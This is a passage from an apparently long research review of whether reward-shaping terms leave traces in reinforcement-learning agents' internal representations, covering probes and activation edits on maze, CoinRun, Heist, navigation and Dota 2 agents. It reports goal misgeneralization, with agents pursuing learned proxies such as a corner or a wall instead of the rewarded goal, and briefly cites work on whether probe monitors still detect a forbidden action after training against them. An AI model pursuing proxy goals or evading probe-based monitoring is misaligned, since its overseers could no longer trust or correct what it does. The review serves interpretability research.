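| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that shaping with the optimal values turns the one-step reward into the optimal advantage. This could help in the division-by-three task, for example. With γ = 1, an agent at remainder 1 with two steps left can add a 1, which leads to remainder 0 and an immediate reward of 0.75 − 0.56 = 0.19, or add a 0, which leads to remainder 2 and a reward of −0.56. Without shaping, the agent would get no reward for either choice until the episode ended.

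On parity the potential gives no such help, because it is 0.75 in both states until the string is finished. With perfect play, only the last step decides the outcome. The agent controls that step half of the time, and then it is certain to win if it has kept count. When it doesn't control the step, it has an even chance of winning.

### What the shaped agents encoded

The probe's lead is its accuracy minus the majority-class baseline. The weak learner was A2C, a basic actor–critic algorithm, and the strong learner was PPO. Under "full credit", every step gets full credit for the final result, while under "discounted credit", earlier steps get less. Returns are fractions of the best achievable return, and random play scores 0.67 on parity and 0.48 on division by three.

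| Training | Parity: return | Parity: probe lead | By three: return | By three: probe lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |
| Shaping with the optimal values | – | +0.30 | – | +0.35 |
| Extra loss for predicting the state | – | +0.28 | – | +0.36 |

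On the parity task, A2C agents didn't learn to win or to keep count, while PPO agents learned to do both to some extent. Agents trained with reward shaping encoded the count about as well as agents trained explicitly to predict it. Allchin concludes that shaping closes the gap by supplying credit directly.

However, the shaped agents probably had a larger training budget than the unshaped ones. The four unshaped rows come from runs with 32 episodes per update. Allchin's default is PPO with 64 episodes per update, and Allchin states no exception for the shaped runs. The comparison on division by three can be made fairer, because Allchin also ran unshaped PPO with 64 episodes per update. Those agents had a lead of +0.36, so shaping added nothing there. Allchin gives no 64-episode figure for unshaped PPO on parity. The parity difference is uncertain even against the 32-episode runs, because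 the 95 per cent interval around PPO's +0.20 extends 11 points either way and so includes +0.30.

The flat potential is a further reason for doubt. With γ = 0.99, the parity term adds 0.99 × 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.0075 to the reward on every step but the last, whatever the agent does. If the final potential is the value in the table, the term adds 0.24 on the last step for an even count and −0.75 for an odd one, which roughly doubles the difference in reward between winning and losing. If the final potential is zero, as the theorem on potential-based shaping requires, the term adds −0.75 on the last step for both even and odd counts. Either way, the term contains no information about the count that the original reward lacks. More training, or a larger final reward, seems a likelier source of the extra 10 points than knowledge learned from the potential. A placebo group would help settle this.

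The probe's target also differs from the potential. On parity, the count varies but the potential does not. On division by three, the potential takes only two values at any one time, so it cannot distinguish all three remainders. To find a trace of the potential itself, one would probe for its value among states with the same number of steps left.

A probe's lead over the majority-class baseline is also hard to compare between agents of different skill. On parity, the lead is about +0.46 for a network trained with full supervision on random strings, but only +0.28 for agents trained to predict the state as they played. This is probably because good players spend more of their time in states where the count is even, which raises the baseline and leaves the probe less room to improve on it. Dividing each lead by the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy would partly correct for this,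 but Allchin reports only the leads for the shaped runs.

Shaping would have had more room to show an effect on harder counting tasks. When the string had to be divisible by 11, PPO's probe lead was +0.19, 31 per cent of the lead that the state-predicting loss gave. When it had to be divisible by five, agents that could see the state on a tenth of the steps had a lead of +0.38, against +0.24 for ordinary PPO. Allchin did not try shaping on either task.

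### Whether the agents used the state

Allchin also edited the activations along the probe's direction, to make the network represent a different state, and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed accordingly. In seven agents trained with a loss for predicting the state, the symbol changed as expected in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, against 0 to 21 per cent for random edits of the same size, so these agents evidently use the state. In five agents trained on reward alone to make the string end in 101, the edit worked in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the random seed, and for two seeds it did no better than a random edit. Allchin reports no edits on shaped agents, so it remains unknown whether the state that a probe finds in them affects their choices.

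In a wider test, agents trained on reward alone often failed to learn the state. Allchin generated 153 random automata, small machines like the two counters, and trained five unshaped PPO agents on each. In 103 of the automata, every symbol permutes the states, so a symbol never takes two different states to the same next state, and an agent that loses count cannot recover the state from recent symbols. The probe recovered on average less than half of the available headroom in 86 of these 103 automata and in 20 of the other 50. The same kind of network could learn the state under direct supervision, so the failures were not due to limited capacity.

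Allchin suggests an explanation. On parity, a single random symbol later in the string makes odd and even equally likely, so an early choice has no effect on the expected reward. For an agent that does not yet react to later symbols, Allchin proves that the learning signal for an early action shrinks at least in proportion to

(c + (1 − c)σ)^s

where c is the share of steps the agent controls, s is the number of later steps, and σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. On parity σ is 0. With c = ½ and ten later steps, the factor is about a thousandth.

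The same mixing shrinks the differences in potential between states. On division by three, the gap between the best and the worst state is 0.75 with one step left but 0.04 with four, so the optimal values give the least guidance in the early steps, where unshaped agents need it most. A potential of 1 for "even" and 0 for "odd", reset to zero at the end, would also leave the optimal policies unchanged, and it would be a better test on parity because it would give a shaping reward for a change of state at every step.

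Pretrained networks need a different baseline. Allchin ran a small trial with the language model Qwen2.5-3B on strings of eight symbols that had to be divisible by seven. Before any reinforcement learning, a probe already identified the remainder with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, against at most 0.20 for guessing. The accuracy fluctuated during training. Two checkpoints of one run, 15 updates apart and both earning most of the achievable reward, scored 1.00 and 0.46, while a checkpoint of another run whose reward had collapsed still scored 0.78. Comparing a shaped and an unshaped language model at one checkpoint each could therefore favor either one by chance.

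### What separate actors and critics encode

The most exact record of a potential should lie in the critic, whose target is V − Φ instead of V. How much of what a critic learns also turns up in the actor? Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, some with layers shared between actor and critic and some with two separate networks. They then estimated the mutual information between each network's features and several other quantities. For PPO, the separate networks differed from the shared one as follows:

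| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The return from here on | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are successive | −96% | +324% |

A hypothetical example in the same paper shows why the actor and critic would differ. An agent on an assembly line inspects parts and accepts or rejects each one. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject". An ideal critic must track how many parts are left, because each will bring reward, and its features may not show whether the current part is defective. The lava-lined passage is a similar case.

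The +37 per cent for the actor is surprising because no gradient from the critic's loss reaches a separate actor, yet it holds more information about the return than the shared network does. Garcin and colleagues consider two explanations. The critic's estimates enter the actor's updates through the advantage, so they might train the actor to extract value information, or they might steer the agent towards states whose images contain more of it. To tell these apart, they divided the information in the actor's features by the information in its observations. The actor kept 90.1 per cent of the available value information when separate and 89.3 per cent when shared, a difference well within the error. But the observations held more value information when the networks were separate, so the critic had mainly changed which states the agent visited.

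Two things weaken this evidence against direct transfer. A share of 89 per cent has little room to rise, and the estimator sometimes understates the information in large images, which forced Garcin and colleagues to cap the ratio at 1. The finding still matters for the search for shaping terms, because if a shaped critic only leads its actor to more informative places, any difference between probes would vanish once both networks processed the same recorded states. Garcin and colleagues did not test this with a shaping term. They varied the architecture, the algorithm and some additional losses, but not the games' rewards.

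An older experiment shows that an actor and a critic can learn different things from the same reward. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent runs through a side-scrolling level to collect a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, next to a wall. When they later moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They then compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. Finally, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

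The critic had therefore learned to assign value to the wall and the actor to move right, although the reward formula includes only the coin. The actor's behaviour fits the way advantages work. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the actor had no experience in which stopping at the wall was better than going on. The measurements cover only the critic's output and the agent's movements, so the coin may still have been decodable from the activations. Even so, a researcher who inferred the reward formula from this critic would have got it wrong. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels made agents pursue it much more often. In the lava maze, whether the network tracks lava or something that accompanies lava may likewise depend on a small number of unusual layouts.

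### Learning values and learning actions

Changing the training algorithm can reorganise a network even when the reward stays the same. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values and picks the action with the highest value. Both agents saw a maze from above and had to make six left-or-right choices to reach a goal worth a reward of 1. Their networks had the same architecture up to the output layer, and both solved the maze.

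Halvagal and colleagues then used the cosine similarity of activations to measure which pairs of positions each network represented alike. They sorted pairs by whether the two positions share a best action, such as going up, and by whether they are equivalent, meaning that relabelling the actions turns one into the other without changing rewards or transitions. In a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top right corner, for example, the top left and bottom right squares are equivalent because going right from one does what going up does from the other. DQN gave similar activations to equivalent positions, whereas PPO gave them to positions with the same best action and showed little sign of grouping equivalent ones.

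The two groupings overlap little enough for the contrast to be meaningful. Of all pairs of positions, 2.4 per cent are equivalent and 30 per cent share a best action. Sixty-two per cent of the equivalent pairs also share a best action, so some of DQN's grouping by action is unavoidable. But only 5 per cent of the pairs that share a best action are equivalent, so equivalence cannot explain PPO's pattern.

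Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent positions in this maze also have equal values. DQN may therefore have grouped positions by value without representing the maze's symmetry. This reading is more relevant to a distance bonus, because a network that sorts positions by value also sorts them by distance to the goal, even without a bonus.

The difference between DQN and PPO could come from their objectives or from their data, because DQN learns from stored past experience and PPO from fresh episodes. To separate these explanations, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA, which learns action values like DQN but from fresh episodes like PPO, on a smaller maze. The SARSA agent grouped positions as DQN did. To help it learn, they gave it a potential-based bonus for getting closer to the goal, which makes it one of the few shaped agents whose activations anyone has examined. They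 mention no bonus for the DQN and PPO agents that they retrained on the smaller maze. Because they trained no SARSA agent without the bonus, the comparison gives some evidence about objectives but cannot show how the bonus affected the network.

A twin agent trained without shaping would be useful for testing a prediction of the theory. If the potential equalled the optimal values, the best action would have a value of zero in every state, and a value-learning network would have much less need to distinguish near positions from far ones. Its activations might then look more like PPO's. A weak potential would have a much smaller effect.

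The contrast was less clear in other games. On CartPole, where an agent balances a pole, both networks had similar activations for states that called for the same action, but only DQN also had similar activations for mirror-image states. On Pong, DQN grouped mirror-image states only slightly, and PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers.

In the maze, PPO's actor and critic shared their layers, and training the actor evidently shaped those layers more than training the critic did. This seems to conflict with Garcin and colleagues' finding that shared PPO layers keep 89 per cent of the available value information, but the two measures differ. Cosine similarity reflects whatever varies most across a layer's activations, while information about value could lie in a few directions that vary little. A linear probe might well find distance to the goal in a PPO agent even when the overall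 similarities do not reveal it.

### Adding or removing a distance bonus partway through

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, did vary a shaping term while keeping the task fixed. The term was a distance bonus with the potential

Φ(s) = D − (distance from s to the goal)

where D is the greatest distance possible. Some agents had the bonus throughout and some never had it. Others started without it and gained it after one, two or three twelfths of training, or started with it and lost it at one of the same points. The tasks included steering a simulated robot arm (UR5), a version of CartPole with a target position, and first-person mazes. The table gives final scores, with the range over the three switching times:

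| Bonus | Robot arm | CartPole with target |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.14 |
| Throughout | 64.2 | 3.9 |
| Added partway | 65.5 to 94.2 | 3.2 to 14.6 |
| Removed partway | 0 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

Park and colleagues focus on the agents that gained the bonus partway through training, which did best in nearly every task. They compare these agents to toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue goals. The agents that lost the bonus are more informative about whether shaping leaves traces. On the robot arm, they finished with a score of zero, just like agents that never had the bonus, so anything it left in their weights didn't help with the task. On CartPole, they may have kept a little of the benefit. But both results concern only task success, and an agent can fail at a task while its activations still encode distance to the goal. Allchin's collapsed language model is an example of that kind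 of failure.

One of the paper's two measurements of the networks themselves is sharpness, the amount by which the policy's loss rises under the most damaging small change to the weights. Park and colleagues report that agents with a late bonus ended in flatter regions, which they link to better generalisation. The differences are small where the comparison is fair. On the robot arm, the best late-bonus agents had a sharpness of 0.61 and the always-shaped agents 0.67. On a spacecraft-landing task, the figures were 7.5 and 8.7, with margins of error of about 3 and 4. As Park and colleagues point out, the lowest value on the robot arm, 0.09, came from the agents that never had the bonus and never learned anything.

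The other measurement comes from a playroom-like maze, where the agent's network has a memory. Park and colleagues ran saved versions of each network through one fixed recording and computed the average distance between its memory states at different time steps. After the bonus arrived, this distance fell faster in the late-bonus agents than in the always-shaped ones. They interpret the fall as a sign that the internal representation was stabilizing, but it could also mean that the network had begun to distinguish fewer situations. Fitting a probe for distance to the goal at each saved version would have helped to decide between these interpretations and shown whether a representation of distance to the goal appeared with the bonus and faded without it.

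The bonus is also not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the goal, but the potential is highest there, and the training procedure makes no exception for final steps. Some of the differences between schedules could therefore come from a change in which policy the reward favors.

### Probing for a named term

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained matched agents with and without a specified shaping term and then probed them for the term's amount or a forecast of it. The nearest match is Wichers, who trained agents with and without a penalty for lost apples and probed them for the variable behind the penalty.

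*Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Reward-shaped Priors* (Botteghi, Obbink and colleagues, 2020) sets out to compare how two rewards affect what a network encodes, such as a robot's position and its distance from a target. The wheeled robot had to drive to the target and was rewarded according to either its distance from the target or its orientation towards it. But the part of the network that encodes the camera and laser readings learns from a separate loss, not from the agent's success. This loss pushes apart the representations of situations with different rewards and favours similar changes of state where the reward changes similarly. Because the loss builds the reward into the representation by design, a difference between the two versions would not show that ordinary training leaves a trace of the reward.

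Two papers from late 2026 probe networks before and after reinforcement learning. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* probes robot policies for task success. It compares policies with and without reward training, but does not compare different rewards. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* penalises a language model for a forbidden action that a probe detects, then checks whether the original probe and a refitted one can still detect it.

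## What maze-navigation agents encode about their training

The maze agents that researchers have examined most closely were rewarded for reaching a goal, with no shaping terms. Their networks still encoded a good deal about how the designers had built the mazes. These traces are easy to mistake for traces of reward, so an experiment on penalties has to distinguish the two.

### Cheese and the top-right corner

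*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained alongside their CoinRun agents. The network steers a mouse towards cheese in mazes from the Procgen benchmark. It takes a picture of the whole maze as input, and has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The description of the training mentions no other reward. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right.

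When the cheese is outside the area where it was placed during training, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. To find out why, Mini and colleagues studied "decision squares", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They sampled 10,000 mazes and dropped those without a decision square and those with cheese in the training area, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, which is the majority-class baseline for predicting the outcome. A logistic regression on three distances in the maze predicted it correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased.

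| Feature | Accuracy of the regression without it |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner is by far the most useful feature, but the reward formula doesn't include it. An agent that maximised its reward would practically always fetch the cheese, because with the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, ten extra steps reduce its value by only 1 per cent.

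Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to go for it. The evidence for the corner is stronger than the evidence for nearby cheese. The researchers repeated the regression on 13 networks whose training areas ranged from three-by-three to 15-by-15 squares. The coefficient for distance to the corner was negative in all 13, while the coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square was zero in three and positive in one.

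### Eleven channels

A convolutional layer arranges its activations in channels. Each channel is a grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. A layer about halfway through the mouse's network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues compared these grids across mazes with cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

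They tested these 11 channels by resampling, which meant running the network on one maze with the channels' values taken from a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when both mazes have cheese in the same place. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 per cent when it was not. The channels therefore affect decisions partly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

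A second test measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes, and added a control with other channels:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But these channels also had more effect than the random ones when the cheese did not move, so they probably carry other information that the network uses. The percentages are small partly because the average includes many corridor squares, where the cheese's position rarely affects the best move.

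Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by editing a single activation. Setting one value in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even past real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path:

P = [π(a_0|s_0) × π(a_1|s_1) × … × π(a_{n−1}|s_{n−1})]^{1/n}

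In 13-by-13 mazes, the per-step probability P averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without deviating only 2.6 per cent of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position. The edits worked less well the further a target lay from the route to the top-right corner, so the mouse's attraction to the corner limited what editing the cheese channels could achieve.

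### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues made two further edits using vectors computed by subtracting one set of activations from another. One of these, the "cheese vector", is the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector while the mouse moved made it much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes, the effect was the same as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to encode the presence of cheese at a particular location rather than a general liking for cheese. Adding the vector had no effect.

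The "top-right vector" is the network's activations in a maze altered so that the mouse could reach a square further up on the right, minus its activations in the original maze. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the top-right corner. Subtracting it did not make the corner less attractive, so the network's preference for the corner cannot depend on this direction alone. Because the vector came from a change to the walls, it may represent an open route at the top right more than a goal. Even so, it promotes movement towards a place that does not appear in the reward formula.

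### Decoding the cheese at each layer

Linear probes can detect whether the maze contains cheese at almost every layer of this network. In tests on a maze without inner walls, covering every combination of mouse and cheese positions, the probes were perfectly accurate at most layers and still about 90 per cent accurate at the output that selects actions. Because the cheese is visible in the input image, high accuracy alone is weak evidence of what training added.

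The number of activations that a probe needs is more informative, because it measures how concentrated the information is. Researchers restricted each probe to the activations that correlated best with the presence of cheese. After the network's first residual block (a small group of layers), the probe needed more than 100 activations for high accuracy. After the second block it needed more than 50, and after the third, where Mini and colleagues found their 11 channels, it needed only one.

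Probes could also predict the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese. They did poorly in the early layers but reached an R² of 0.98 at the layer with the 11 channels. The network had never received a distance bonus, so finding that an agent encodes distance is not enough to show that it was trained with one. The test has limits, because an empty maze is unlike anything in training and straight-line distance is easy to calculate from two positions. Walking distance around walls, the variable behind the bonus in the lava maze, would be harder to encode.

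A probe could detect cheese from across the maze, but at that distance the cheese made almost no difference to what the mouse did. Adding cheese to the empty maze changed the mouse's preferred moves near the cheese and hardly anywhere else. The cheese's effect on the network's later layers was strongest when the mouse stood next to it and had largely faded about four squares away along the diagonal.

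### Keys in a fixed order

In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. In 2026, researchers trained a small network with five convolutional layers on this game for about 800 million steps. They then removed the locks and put the keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could now go straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

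Linear probes on the network's layers predicted which object was the agent's current target and in which direction it should move:

| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
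| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The middle rows suggest that the network first identifies the target and then computes how to reach it. The first and last rows are harder to believe. Single channels in the first layer detected the blue key with over 90 per cent accuracy, and the blue key is the target whenever it is present, so a probe with access to the whole layer should do much better than 20 per cent. The last layer leads into the action probabilities, so an agent that plays well must encode a direction there in some form. In both layers, the probe may have missed information that the network encodes. A probe on the raw picture would also be a useful comparison, because the keys that remain in view determine the current target.

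The researchers could change the agent's target by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In the fourth convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key first in 94 per cent of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52 per cent. They traced the effect of positive offsets to strongly negative activations over the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. As the agent collected keys, these activations rose towards zero, and the average of one channel went from −12.6 to −0.8. A positive offset thus makes the activations resemble those from a later stage of the game. The reason a negative offset leads to the red key is less clear. When the researchers set the activations over selected regions to zero, the agent avoided those regions in every trial.

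These results come from one game and one small network, mostly from a single saved version of it. Many of the edits also pushed activations far outside their normal range. Comparing the Heist network with the mouse's is still useful for designing probes. The mouse's network had channels that tracked the cheese, while the Heist network used the same channels for every object and distinguished the objects by the level of activity. A search for one dedicated "lava channel" could miss a variable encoded by activity level in shared channels, though a linear probe on the whole layer could still find it.

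### Regularities in the levels

The agents' tendency to head for the corner and the order of the keys are traces of level design. They come from regularities in the levels and could arise without any change to the reward formula. The causal evidence for the corner is good. Langosco and colleagues kept the reward fixed and varied the size of the area in which the cheese could appear during training. Agents trained with larger areas did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Research on shaping terms lacks this kind of graded comparison, although this one covers only behaviour. Mini and colleagues also compared the other networks only by their behaviour, so it remains unknown how the internal representation of the corner changes with the size of the area.

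The effects of level design and reward can even be impossible to separate. If the cheese is always in the exact corner, a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner are identical at every step, so the choice between them does not affect the trained network. The agent's attraction to the corner is therefore not evidence that the designer rewarded the corner rather than the cheese.

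Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows how level design can produce behaviour that looks like the result of a shaping bonus. They adapted Heist so that the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, with rewards only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent regularly went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Someone who saw this behaviour could reasonably infer that the designer had added a bonus for keys. A probe for the number of keys left might also succeed, which would seem to confirm that mistaken inference.

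It is also hard to predict from the training levels which regularity an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in a much larger set of maze agents. Both teams used convolutional networks and the PPO algorithm, so the difference must come from smaller details of the set-up.

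In their main experiment, Brown and Young first rewarded agents for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained them for another three million steps to reach a different kind. In later tests with pairs of objects, features of the first goal still attracted the agents, even when the second goal lacked those features. This trace came from a reward and survived a period without it, which makes it more plausible that a shaping term withdrawn during training could leave a lasting mark. However, the mazes in the second stage did not contain the first object, so nothing there taught the agents to ignore it. A designer who removes a lava penalty but leaves the lava in place gives the agent many more chances to unlearn its caution.

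### Collisions without a collision penalty

Findings about goals suggest that an agent trained with a lava penalty will form a representation of lava. Networks seem to form compact representations of things they must find in order to act well, and an agent has to detect lava to avoid it. But the need to detect something can arise without a penalty. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) provides a clear example.

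Wijmans and colleagues trained agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses without vision. The main inputs were the goal's position and the agent's position and heading. Agents received a reward of 2.5 for stopping at the goal. Each step also earned the number of metres by which it brought the agent closer to the goal, minus 0.001. Collisions carried no penalty, yet a linear probe on the agent's memory detected whether the last action had caused one with 98 per cent accuracy on held-out data. Using only ten of the 3,072 activations, the probe still reached 96 per cent. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, but the accuracy from always guessing the more common outcome would be a fairer baseline and could be higher.

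The probe's score reflects the fact that a blind agent can discover walls only by bumping into them. Because robot designers often penalise collisions, an observer who had only the score might attribute it to a collision penalty. This agent's training had no such penalty, and adding one could have raised the probe's accuracy by at most two points. Deadly lava can mislead an observer in the same way.

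The agents received two shaping terms, the distance bonus and the small step penalty. Wijmans and colleagues did not train agents without these terms, so their results do not show what either one added. They did vary the number of training houses. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths and never learned to follow walls. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. The number of houses therefore affected the agent's strategy, and probably also what the network needed to store.

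Level design can also hide a penalty from a probe. If lava is always on the left side of the maze, an agent can avoid the penalty by keeping to the right. Its network might then contain no useful representation of lava, and a lava probe would find nothing even though the penalty had changed the agent's behaviour. The trace would be an aversion to the left, much like the mouse's attraction to the top right.

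### An experiment on the step penalty

The missing experiment is to train the same maze agent with and without a penalty. For the step penalty, the first difficulty is that it is constant, so there is no variable to probe for. What it changes can be calculated exactly. Suppose the exit gives 1, each step costs 0.01, γ is 0.99 and there is no time limit. An agent that leaves the maze on step T has the return

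0.99^{T−1} − 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^{T−1}) = 1.99 × 0.99^{T−1} − 1

An agent that dies in lava on step T has a return of 0.99 × 0.99^{T−1} − 1, and one that wanders forever has a return of −1. Apart from the constant −1, these are the returns of an agent that has no step penalty but gets 1.99 at the exit and 0.99 for dying in lava. The step penalty is therefore equivalent to a reward for ending the episode, however it ends. With the discount factor of 0.999 from the cheese mazes, the equivalent rewards would be 10.99 and 9.99.

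In a maze without lava, the step penalty only rescales and shifts the value of each state, so a linear probe for value would find the same information with or without it. The best place to look for a behavioural trace is a maze with lava and no reachable exit. Dying and wandering are equally good there without the penalty, but the penalty lowers the return by 0.01 if the agent dies at once and by 1 if it wanders forever.

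The calculation also suggests a control group. One group of agents would train with the exit reward alone, a second with the step penalty as well, and a third with the equivalent rewards of 1.99 and 0.99 and no step penalty. For any given policy, the second and third groups have the same advantages in every state. If their networks encode the same things, the penalty has left no trace beyond the effect of those rewards. If they differ, the difference probably comes from how training proceeded, since the critic in the second group must first learn the constant −1.

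Brown and Young's public code would be a practical starting point. Their agents learn in eight-by-eight mazes and need only three million steps per stage, against 200 million for the cheese network. The reward is 1 at the goal and −0.1 for every other step. An agent that fails for all 200 steps of an episode loses 20, so the penalty alone could teach it to reach the goal. However, all 298 agents had the same penalty, and Brown and Young did not probe their activations, so the existing agents cannot show what the penalty contributed.

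### An experiment on the lava penalty

For the lava penalty, the experiment should vary the reward and the levels together:

| | Lava anywhere in the maze | Lava always on the left |
|---|---|---|
| No lava penalty | Group A | Group B |
| Lava penalty | Group C | Group D |

Training eight agents in each of the four groups, with the same eight sets of initial weights in every group, would make 32 agents. Langosco and colleagues report 30 hours of GPU time per run, so 32 runs would take 960 hours at that rate, and much less in Brown and Young's smaller mazes. Placebo agents trained with a penalty for striped tiles would add to the total.

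The lava should be harmless in the main version of the experiment, so that stepping into it does not end the episode. Otherwise groups A and B would learn to detect lava to survive, and the penalty would add little. A second version with deadly lava would show how much of the effect remains in the more realistic case. In that version, the number of activations a probe needs may be a more sensitive measure than its accuracy, because a penalty could concentrate the information about lava in fewer activations even if accuracy is already close to 100 per cent.

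The researcher would then run all the networks on the same new mazes, with lava on both sides. If probes detect lava better in group C than in group A, the penalty has left a trace. If the same gap appears between groups D and B, the trace does not depend on varied lava positions. If it doesn't, the researcher should test all four groups in mazes without lava. If group D then tends to keep right more than group B does, the penalty has taught group D to prefer a place.

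The resampling test could then show whether the agents use what the probes find. The researcher would use a fixed rule to choose the channels that track lava on one set of mazes, then replace those channels' values on another set with values from mazes where the lava lies elsewhere. Mini and colleagues picked their channels by eye, which they acknowledge may have favoured channels with a large effect on behaviour. Replacing random channels, as they did, would serve as a control.

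If the maze agent is a language model, researchers also need measurements from before training. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* extracts activation patterns for rewarded and punished paths through a neutral maze. Adding the punishment pattern makes a model more negative and uncertain in unrelated tasks, even if the model has never trained on the maze.

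## What game-playing agents encode about rewarded events

Most of the maze agents earned reward only for reaching a goal. Agents for competitive games vary much more in how much shaping they received. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained with twenty shaping terms. DeepMind's capture-the-flag agent had thirteen rewarded events, and its chess program AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result of the game. Researchers published probes of all three between 2018 and 2021. The probes of AlphaZero found a great deal, which suggests that shaping is not the main reason networks encode the kinds of events it rewards.

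### Twenty shaping terms in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base, the ancient. Along the way, heroes collect gold and experience, which make them stronger, and attack the towers and barracks that protect the ancient. A game takes about 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning gives very little information about any one of them. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's developers dealt with this by writing a reward function at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game. They later made only minor changes to it. The resulting agent beat the world champions in April 2019.

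| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Team |
| Death of the hero | −1 | Hero |
| Death of the courier, which carries items | −2 | Team |
| Experience gained, per point | 0.002 | Hero |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Hero |
| Gold spent on items without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Change in health, as a share of the maximum | 2 | Hero |
| Change in mana (energy for spells), as a share of the maximum | 0.75 | Hero |
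| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Last hit (striking the final blow on a unit) | −0.16 | Hero |
| Deny (killing a unit of one's own side before the enemy can) | 0.15 | Hero |
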